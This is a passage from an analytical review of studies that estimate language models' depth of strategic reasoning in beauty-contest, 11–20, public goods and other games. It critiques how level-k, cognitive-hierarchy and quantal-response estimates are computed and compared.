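| Levels in the two games | Same conversation, fixed levels | Same conversation, level chosen afresh | Different conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
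| 1 and 1 | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| 1 and 2, in either order | 0% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 and 2 | 40% | 16% | 16% |

The last column comes from pairing the first game of one conversation with the second game of another. If levels match more often within conversations than between them, each conversation behaves to some extent like a separate player. If they match equally often, the shape of the distribution is the only support for treating the samples as a population of players.

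Kader and Lee have data of the right kind. They pooled their 100 beauty-contest answers in one likelihood, as if each came from a different subject, but fitted each of their 100 conversations of 16 guessing games separately. The log-likelihood for one conversation is

log L = Σ_r ln [ Σ_k f_k h_k(r) ]

where h_k(r) is the probability that a level-k player would give the observed answer in game r. Because the sum over levels is inside the sum over games, this formula lets the level change from one game to the next. The share f_k is then the proportion of the 16 answers at level k. A player who keeps one level throughout needs a different formula:

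log L = ln [ Σ_k f_k Π_r h_k(r) ]

Here f_k is the probability that the whole conversation is at level k. Fitting both formulas to all 100 conversations, with the same shares f_k for each conversation, would show which formula describes the answers better. Kader and Lee instead averaged their separate estimates for each model, and an average can't distinguish between the two. An average of 60% level 1 and 40% level 2 could come from 100 conversations that each switch between levels, or from 60 that stay at level 1 and 40 that stay at level 2.

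The result would also determine how much evidence the answers contain. If ρ is the correlation between levels in the same conversation, N answers in conversations of m games are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. Kader and Lee's 1,600 answers per model would be worth 1,600 if ρ were 0, about 190 if it were 0.5, and 100 if it were 1. These numbers still describe only one model under one set of instructions.

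If depth persisted through a conversation, the result would need careful interpretation, because the model can see its earlier answers. Two conversations with the same model and the same prompts differ only in the text the model has written so far, so any lasting difference in depth has to come from that text. (If each session has its own persona, the difference is in the prompt.) Copying an earlier number is unlikely to keep the level the same in the guessing games, since level 2 means 525 in one game and 250 in another. Researchers could also replace the first answer in a conversation with one from a different level. If the later answers moved to the new level, the earlier text would be keeping the depth stable, and the apparent "player" would be the result of a random first answer.

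*MacBehaviour* (2024), a software package for behavioural experiments on language models, already supports both many trials in one conversation and one trial per conversation. Its developers found slightly different results when they varied the design. If a model's depth of reasoning did not persist from one game to another, that would be evidence against treating its samples as a population of fixed types. It would not by itself show that models differ from people, whose depth can also vary between games.

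No published study of language models seems to have run this test on depth of reasoning. Kader and Lee have made their data public, so other researchers could start with their 100 conversations.

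## When guesses fall over repeated rounds, is that depth or learning?

In the first round of a beauty contest, players have only the rules and their expectations about one another, so researchers can count the steps of reasoning from an assumed starting point such as 50. From the second round on, players also know the last average, and counting from 50 no longer reliably measures how many steps they take. Suppose every player guesses two-thirds of the last average. If they start at 33.3, they will guess 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9 in the next three rounds and 0.9 in the tenth. Counted from 50, they seem to go from one step to ten, although they take only one step each round.

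Nagel's correction restarts the count from the previous round's average. If that average is A, a guess of x has a depth of

k = log(x/A) / log(p)

After an average of 30, a guess of 20 has a depth of 2.26 counted from 50 but exactly 1 counted from 30.

Re-anchored depth counts reasoning steps from the previous round's average. If everyone takes k steps, the average falls by a fraction 1 − p^k each round. With p = 2/3, that is 33% for one step, 56% for two and 70% for three. A group whose average keeps falling by a third is therefore reasoning at a constant depth of one step. If its depth were rising, the percentage drop would grow from round to round.

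The correction is less useful in late rounds. If the previous round's average was 2, a guess of 2 counts as zero steps, a guess of 1 as 1.7 and a guess of 0 as infinitely many.

### Rival explanations for falling guesses

Guesses can also fall because players copy the last winning number, or because they learn from past rounds what others are likely to guess. Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, used repeated contests to test a simple model of this adaptive learning. The table shows what different players would guess in a third round with p = 2/3, after averages of 36 and 24 in the first two rounds.

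| How the player chooses | Guess | Depth from 50 | Depth from the last average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last target | 16 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Expects another 24 and takes one step | 16 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Expects the mean of both rounds, 30, and takes one step | 20 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Expects the average to fall by a third again and takes one step | 10.7 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Takes two steps from the last average | 10.7 | 3.8 | 2 |

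Re-anchoring does not distinguish the first two players, even though the first doesn't think about the other players. Researchers could tell them apart by changing p between rounds. If p dropped to 1/2 for the third round, the first player, who copies, would still name 16, while the second would name 12.

The last two players also both guess 10.7, because each expects an average of 16. One reached that average by extending a trend, and the other by working out what level-1 players would do. If computer-controlled opponents held the average at 24 for several rounds, the player extending the trend would stop expecting it to fall and would guess 16, but the other would keep guessing 10.7.

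Guesses can fall over repeated rounds even without feedback. In *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, Weber (2003) had people repeat the game without telling them any results, and their guesses still moved towards equilibrium. Since they had no winning number or average to learn from, they must have changed how they thought about the game or the other players. Researchers could run the same test on a language model by repeating the question in one conversation and withholding the results.

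### Eleven copies of one model

Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of the same model play ten rounds, once with p = 2/3 and once with p = 4/3. After each round, they told each copy the average, the target and whether it had won, but not the winning number. The prompt also included the results of all earlier rounds.

With p = 2/3, o1-preview started at about level 2 and the other models mostly at levels 0 and 1. All of them guessed lower over time, and all except Gemini 1.5 Flash were close to 0 by the tenth round. With p = 4/3, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 100. The reasoning models generally got there sooner than the ordinary ones, and o1-preview was the fastest.

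Kader and Lee conclude that models given enough feedback achieve higher orders of strategic reasoning. But they describe late guesses on the first-round scale instead of restarting the count of reasoning steps each round. A group that begins at 33 and takes one step each round is below 1 by the tenth round, so guesses can fall toward 0 without any increase in depth.

Measuring steps from the previous round's average changes the result most for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Kader and Lee put its final guesses at about level 3, or roughly 15. If its first-round average was between 33 and 50, it took only 0.2 to 0.3 steps per round.

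Climbing to 100 takes even less strategic reasoning. A group that starts at 50 and takes one step a round reaches the upper limit in the fourth round. Four of the models that reached 100 had an estimated τ of zero in the one-shot version of this game. With feedback, they could have climbed just by copying the target given in the prompt, which was always above the last average.

The reasoning models' faster convergence is better evidence of a difference in depth, since a faster fall means more steps per round. But part of o1-preview's lead came from its lower starting point, and a model that extends a trend also converges faster. Kader and Lee report that the reasoning models converged much as people do when p = 2/3 and seemed to converge faster than people when p = 4/3.

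### Lu's repeated contests

Lu does restart the count. The data cover 30 six-round contests with p = 2/3 among the older models that also played the one-shot contests. The prompt showed every player's choice, the average, the target and the winners for up to three past rounds.

By the sixth round, Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were choosing numbers close to 0, but their re-anchored depths stayed between 0 and 1.4 on average. Depths this small can explain the fall, since a group that starts at 40 and takes 1.4 steps a round reaches about 2 by the sixth. Most models' depths rose a little. GPT-4's depth overtook GPT-3.5's from the second round, but GPT-3.5 still earned the most in every round.

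Lu also ran five-round contests with groups of ten players, using GPT-3.5, PaLM or both. PaLM's guesses stayed near 50 when it played only against copies of itself, even though the prompt showed a target near 33 after every round. In mixed groups, PaLM's guesses fell, and fell faster when more of the players were GPT-3.5. Lu concludes that mixed groups speed up learning.

Copying the winners would explain both results. If all ten players name 50, they tie and share the prize, so copying a winner means naming 50 again. Once GPT-3.5 is in the group and wins with lower numbers, copying a winner brings PaLM's guesses down. A player who best-responded to the last average would have moved away from 50 in either group.

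Another of Lu's simulations shows a limit of the depth score. Lu programmed some players to always name 0 and told the language models so in the prompt. When most opponents always named 0, PaLM could switch to 0, the best answer, as early as the second round, while GPT-3.5 approached it gradually. But Lu reports that GPT-3.5's depth rose from level 0 to level 1 while most PaLM players stayed at level 0.

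### Contributions that don't fall

Teo found little sign of learning when groups of four Qwen 2.5 players played ten rounds of the public goods game, seeing each other's contributions after each round. In data from 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size. They fell in only a few settings, all with the 3-billion-parameter model under the competitive frame, and by at most 0.63 tokens a round.

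Teo then told the 32-billion-parameter model which round was the last. A player who wants only money might contribute in earlier rounds to keep the others cooperating, but has no reason to contribute in the last one. The model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one. Teo concludes that the models hold a fixed level throughout a game, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end.

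A player with a fixed level can produce both Teo's results and those of Kader and Lee. In the beauty contest, the guesses of a player who always reasons one step from the last average approach 0, because that starting point falls every round. In the public goods game, contributing loses money in any single round, so a money-maximising player at any level above 0 would contribute nothing from the first round instead of gradually contributing less.

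The feedback differs too. Copying the last target in a beauty contest moves a player closer to equilibrium, but copying the others' contributions in a public goods game keeps contributions where they are. The models differ as well. Teo tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters and prompted them for only a number, whereas Kader and Lee included some models trained to reason at length. Teo notes that the 2026 study *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found larger models defecting in the last round, and suggests that reasoning backwards may appear only in models larger than those Teo tested.

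Play in public goods games is at best an indirect measure of depth because it also reflects willingness to cooperate. Teo measures depth by the slope of the model's contributions against the other players'. The slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 of people who cooperate if others do. But a player who wants only money would have a slope of 0, so a steeper slope shows more conditional cooperation, not more steps of reasoning.

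Flat contributions don't show that a model ignores the other players, either. Suppose every player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' last average. If everyone starts at 8 tokens, contributions rise to 8.8, then 9.3, and level off at 10. The players still respond to each other in every round after contributions level off. To test for static play, researchers would have to check whether a model's contributions follow changes in what the others gave.

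The last-round result is also weaker evidence about backward reasoning than it seems, because contributing nothing in the final round requires no prediction of anyone else's choice. Backward reasoning begins in the ninth round, when a player realises that the others will give nothing in the tenth, so cooperation in the ninth can't be rewarded. A model that keeps contributing in the tenth may simply favour cooperation.

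### Does a model retrieve a level by type of game?

Teo's main evidence for retrieval is that the 32-billion-parameter model's contributions varied with the kind of game but not with the round. The model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the game was known to last ten rounds. Smaller models and base models showed no such difference.

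But a player who calculated would also cooperate more in the open-ended game. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens a round. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute earns 44 once, and then 20 a round if the others stop contributing. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much on average when the chance of another round is 50% or higher. Teo used only 80%, where retrieval and calculation predict the same change. Lowering the chance to 30% would separate them, because a model that had merely learned to cooperate in games without a fixed end would still contribute more than in the ten-round game.

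The beauty contest provides some evidence against the idea that a model stores a single level for each type of game. Kader and Lee left out the number of players, and Teo changed the 3-billion-parameter model's numerical precision. Each change moved the estimated depth by more than a step, even though the type of game stayed the same. Teo also ran the beauty contest for only one round, so the only evidence that models hold their level across rounds comes from the public goods game.

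### Fitting learning models to play

No published study seems to have fitted rival learning models to language models' guesses in a repeated beauty contest, but two 2026 studies did so for other games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a 150-round game in which an employee works or shirks and an employer decides whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee against an algorithm that adapted to their choices.

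The researchers compared three learning models. In reinforcement learning, a player repeats choices that have earned high rewards and does not model the opponent. In fictitious play, a player predicts the opponent's next move from past moves and chooses the best response. In influence play, the player also accounts for how their own choices affect the opponent. The researchers then simulated play from the best-fitting model and compared the simulated choices with the real ones.

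| Player | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked, real and simulated | Rounds with a switch, real and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34%, 35% | 46%, 48% |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34%, 32% | 53%, 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | reinforcement learning | 5%, 59% | 4%, 9% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | influence play | 47%, 44% | 70%, 69% |
| DeepSeek | reinforcement learning | 1%, 66% | 0.4%, 7% |
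| DeepSeek, predicting first | fictitious play | 40%, 34% | 39%, 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | influence play | 23%, 26% | 22%, 29% |

Reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek best but failed to reproduce their play. Both language models shirked in nearly every round, so there was hardly any learning to describe. In *Learning to Play the Guessing Game*, Marian, Coman and Bartha (2011) simulated beauty contests using two learning models that other researchers had based on experimental data. The simulated guesses also matched people's guesses poorly.

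Asking a language model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own changed which learning model fitted its choices best. Part of this change comes from the method, because Sohail and colleagues used the prediction to select the best reply. A language model whose choices best fit a sophisticated learning model may also predict poorly. Influence play fitted Gemini's choices best, yet Gemini predicted the employer's move less accurately than chance.

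In a second game, rock–paper–scissors against opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2, the same prompt had a different effect on DeepSeek. Without the prompt, its play fitted a model in which players adjust their depth to the opponent, but with the prompt it fitted fictitious play. The best evidence that depth itself can change comes from GPT-5, whose estimated level was usually one above the opponent's for all three opponents. People clearly managed this only against level 0. These estimates leave out the 45% of rounds in which no single level was more likely than not.

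*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how players can improve without reasoning more deeply. The researchers collected 300-round games of rock–paper–scissors against 15 programmed opponents. They had a search system, AlphaEvolve, write short programs that predict each player's moves, instead of choosing learning models in advance. These programs predicted play better than a standard type of learning model that the researchers had adapted to the game.

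Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the simpler opponents more often than people did and found the opponents' patterns sooner. But the programs that model how people and all the language models play describe level-1 players, who forecast the opponent's next move without considering what the opponent expects of them. The programs differ in what they track. The program for people counts how often the opponent plays each move, and the Gemini programs also take the previous move into account.

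The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, not as proof. Many opponents also followed fixed patterns, which a level-1 player can exploit fully. The results therefore show only that the models could win more often without reasoning further, not that they were unable to do so.

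## Does a model keep the same depth from one game to another?

If depth of reasoning is a property of the model, an estimate from one game should help to predict how the model plays another. The strictest test is whether a model reasons at the same level in every game. A weaker test is whether models keep the same ranking even if their levels change, so that the model that reasons further in the beauty contest also does so in the 11–20 game. Levels that fail both tests could still be useful if researchers could predict when they would change.

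Agranov and colleagues note that a player's measured level also depends on what the player believes about level-0 play and about the other players, so it can change between games even if the player's ability stays the same.

### How stable people's levels are

The human benchmark comes from *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015). Subjects played two families of games: four undercutting games, which are payoff tables loosely similar to the 11–20 game, and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-person guessing games. The researchers estimated each subject's level separately in each family and found no correlation between the two estimates. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help predict which had the higher level in the other.

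Individual levels and rankings persisted moderately across the undercutting games but not at all across the guessing games. This partly explains why levels did not correlate between the two families of games, since a level that changes unpredictably from one guessing game to the next is largely noise. Short quizzes on strategic reasoning and general intelligence mostly did not predict levels in either family.

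Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several ways of deciding and that the game affects which one they use. In an earlier draft, they report changing a guessing game's payoffs so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did. Play hardly changed, and very few subjects chose those guesses, so the subjects were probably not working out best responses in the original game either. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's own subjects matched the level-k predictions more often, but they had longer instructions and had to pass a test on best responses before playing.

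Groups are more stable across games than individuals. In both families, the overall distribution of levels resembled those in previous studies, and Camerer and colleagues found that using one τ for all their games made the fit only slightly worse. The right benchmark for a language model therefore depends on whether its repeated samples count as one player or many. If they count as one, a level that changes between games would be much like human behavior, but if they count as many, a large change in their average level would make them less stable than human groups.

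### The three games compared

Kader and Lee estimated τ in the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 guessing games, in which each of two players aims for a multiple of the other's guess. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets for the guessing games and the 11–20 game. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not play the guessing games. The last column is for the costless version of the 11–20 game, in which undercutting further costs nothing extra.

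| Player | Beauty contest | Guessing games | 11–20 game | Costless 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.84 (1.78 to 4.08) | 1.21 (1.11 to 1.31) | 1.60 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 4.00 | 1.94 (1.29 to 2.91) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.70) | 1.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 (0.00 to 1.43) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.51 (0.68 to 2.51) | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.22) | 1.89 |
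| GPT-4 | 2.39 | – | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.97) | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | – | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 |
| Humans | 0.00 | 1.78 (0.81 to 3.00) | 3.14 (2.17 to 3.65) | 2.45 |

The models clearly fail the strict test. All six have a lower τ in the 11–20 game than in the beauty contest, and for the four that also played the guessing games, τ in those games is in between. People show the opposite pattern, with a τ below every model's in the beauty contest and above every model's in the 11–20 game.

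The ranking is more stable between the beauty contest and the guessing games, where 5 of the 6 pairs of models keep their order. Between the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, 8 of the 15 pairs keep their order, 4 reverse it and 3 tie at zero. Five of those 8 pairs include o1-preview, which comes first in all three games. Among the other models, only 3 pairs keep their order, while 4 reverse it. Reasoning models also have a less consistent advantage in the 11–20 game, where Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking scores below GPT-4.

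### How much of the change comes from the method?

Some of the change may come from the different anchors. Scattered answers lower τ in the beauty contest, but in the 11–20 game a separate random type accounts for them. This probably exaggerates the difference between the human estimates, which are 1.1 for Nagel's students (from Camerer and colleagues) and 2.36 for Arad and Rubinstein's own students. The human estimate still rises between the games, but by about 1.3 steps instead of 3.1.

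Arad and Rubinstein's 2.36 and Kader and Lee's 3.14 are figures for the same students. One likely reason for the difference is Kader and Lee's rule for the 11–20 game, in which a player takes the average expected request, rounds it and subtracts one. But the bonus depends on undercutting the opponent's exact request, not the average. At τ = 2.36, a step-3 player expects 16% of opponents to ask for 20, 38% to ask for 19 and 45% to ask for 18. The average is 18.7, which rounds to 19, so the rule gives 18, although 17 earns slightly more (26.1 compared with 25.7).

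The rounding may also determine some of the estimates. Under the rule, a step-2 player's request falls from 19 to 18 when τ passes 1, and a step-4 player's falls from 18 to 17 when τ passes 2.45. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's estimate in the basic game is 1.00, the first threshold, and the human estimate in the costless game is 2.45, the second.

Kader and Lee also point out that a Poisson distribution has one peak, so it fits answers with several peaks badly. Suppose 70 of 100 requests are for 19 and 30 are for 16. The level-k model can place 70% of players at level 1 and 30% at level 4, for an average of 1.9. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who reason at most four steps ask for 16 only if τ is above about 6.5, and then hardly anyone is left at step 1 to ask for 19. The best fit is a τ of about 1, with the requests for 16 treated as random.

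This matters most for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In the basic 11–20 game, the level-k fit puts it at or above the human level, but its τ is only 1.00. In the costless version, most of its answers move to level 1 and far fewer are at higher levels, yet its τ rises to 1.89 because the answers now have a single peak. Its depth therefore falls when measured by the level-k fit but rises when measured by τ.

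The low score for o1-preview in the 11–20 game is more reliable. The level-k fit also shows little reasoning beyond level 1, and o1-preview's raw requests were higher than people's. However, asking for less costs money in this game, while naming a lower number in the beauty contest has no direct cost. A model with a less certain prediction of its opponent's request could therefore stop after fewer steps in the 11–20 game without being less able to reason.

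In the guessing games, the ranges of allowed guesses limit how many levels researchers can tell apart. The first player's guess reaches equilibrium by level 2 in 5 of the 16 games and by level 4 in 8, so an equilibrium guess often requires little depth. In Kader and Lee's counts, o1-preview made more equilibrium guesses than people did in 12 of the 16 games, including all eight in which repeated best responses lead towards lower numbers but only four of the eight in which they lead upwards. The weaker result in the upward games resembles o1-preview's weak result in the beauty contest with p = 4/3, although people may also do better in the upward games, several of which need only one or two steps.

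### Consistent against different opponents

In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) claim that language models reason at consistent levels. They paired six models and had each pair play 30 rounds of each of 15 small matrix games. Four of the games were classics, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the rest were randomly generated. They then fitted a level-k model and a Poisson hierarchy.

They set the maximum level at four, which means levels 0 to 3 in their formulas, because adding another level hardly improved the fit. The cap may reflect the games as much as the models, since games this small can distinguish only a few levels.

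Liu and colleagues use the average level to measure ability and the variance to measure stability. They describe the variance as that of the level distribution, but the variances they report are too small for this. DeepSeek-V3 has an average level of 0.66 and a variance of 0.008, while whole-number levels with that average must have a variance of at least 0.22. The reported variance presumably measures how much the average level changed between opponents.

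Their claim of consistency concerns different opponents in the same game, so it doesn't conflict with the changes Kader and Lee report between games. The claim may also be weaker than it sounds, because the baseline prompt gives the rules and payoffs but no past moves. Unless the prompt also identifies the opponent, a model receives the same prompt whoever it faces, and only random variation could change its level.

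Liu and colleagues also tested two additions to the prompt. In the chat condition, the model discussed the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model. In the memory condition, the prompt included the moves and payoffs from all previous rounds. The table gives the average levels from the level-k fit.

| Model | Baseline | Chat | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.96 |
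| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.08 |

Memory raised the average level for all six models, and chat lowered it for all except DeepSeek-V3. The Poisson fit shows the same pattern. But the higher scores with memory may reflect learning from past moves rather than deeper reasoning.

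Memory also increased the variance between opponents for five of the six models in the level-k fit, as expected once the prompts differed, but for only three in the Poisson fit. The baseline ranking also depends on the fit. Llama 3.1 70B comes first in the level-k fit but third in the Poisson fit, where it averages 0.75 compared with 1.25 for GPT-4o.

### Measuring precision instead of steps

Researchers can use quantal response equilibrium to compare play across games without counting levels. It combines quantal response with the assumption that players correctly anticipate one another's errors. Its measure of precision, λ (lambda), plays the same role as γ in Jia and colleagues' model, with 0 meaning random play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) applied quantal response equilibrium to seven language models in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. The study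 has four main games, but the corrected version reports λ for only two.

In Strategic Claim, each player sees a private value from 1 to 6, claims a value at least that high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The other game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | λ in Strategic Claim (95% interval) | λ in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) | 0.00 |
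| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00) | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70 to 0.86) | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68) | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47 to 0.58) | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | no valid estimate | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no valid estimate | no valid estimate |

These estimates can't show whether the models rank alike in both games, because every valid estimate in the prisoner's dilemma is zero. Since defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, λ is above zero only if a model defects more than half the time. The models cooperated in about 90% of valid responses, so they get the same score as a player who tosses a coin, even though their play was far from random.

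The size of λ can't be compared between games either, because it depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would divide λ by ten without changing anyone's choices. Even within Strategic Claim, a high λ is doubtful evidence of strategic thinking, because a model that assumed a fixed tendency to bluff predicted new choices better than the quantal response model did.

The first version of the study, released in March 2026, reported much stronger results. It described a trade-off between skill in Strategic Claim and skill in a game about predicting a partner's confidence, with a correlation of −0.95. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since withdrawn this finding. Counting only valid responses leaves four models and a correlation of −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to +0.85.

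The main cause was a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, and the software silently filled in a move. In Strategic Claim, it entered a claim of 1, which counted as not bluffing and so looked like honesty. In the prisoner's dilemma it entered defection, which looked like self-interest, and in an auction used as a comparison it entered the equilibrium bid, which looked like perfect play. These substitutes made up 99.5% of Kimi K2 Thinking's moves in Strategic Claim and 78% in the prisoner's dilemma.

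### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody seems to have published comparable depth estimates from several games for the leading models of late 2026. Zhang and Sarkar come closest with four games, but they measured how accurately models follow a described opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest exactly correct answers in every game, while the order of the other three models changed from game to game.

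Researchers would first need to know how much an estimate varies within one game. For o1-preview, Kader and Lee's estimates from different versions of the beauty contest range from 0.95 to 7.09, a wider range than across the three games. Variation this large within one game makes it hard to attribute a difference between games to the games themselves.

A better study would give each model several wordings of every game and use the same estimator for all of them. The games would have the same number of distinguishable levels, and each prompt would describe the level-0 player. If a model's estimates then agreed across wordings but differed between games, its depth would depend on the game. But differences between games would be weak evidence about either the games or the model if the estimates varied just as much between wordings.
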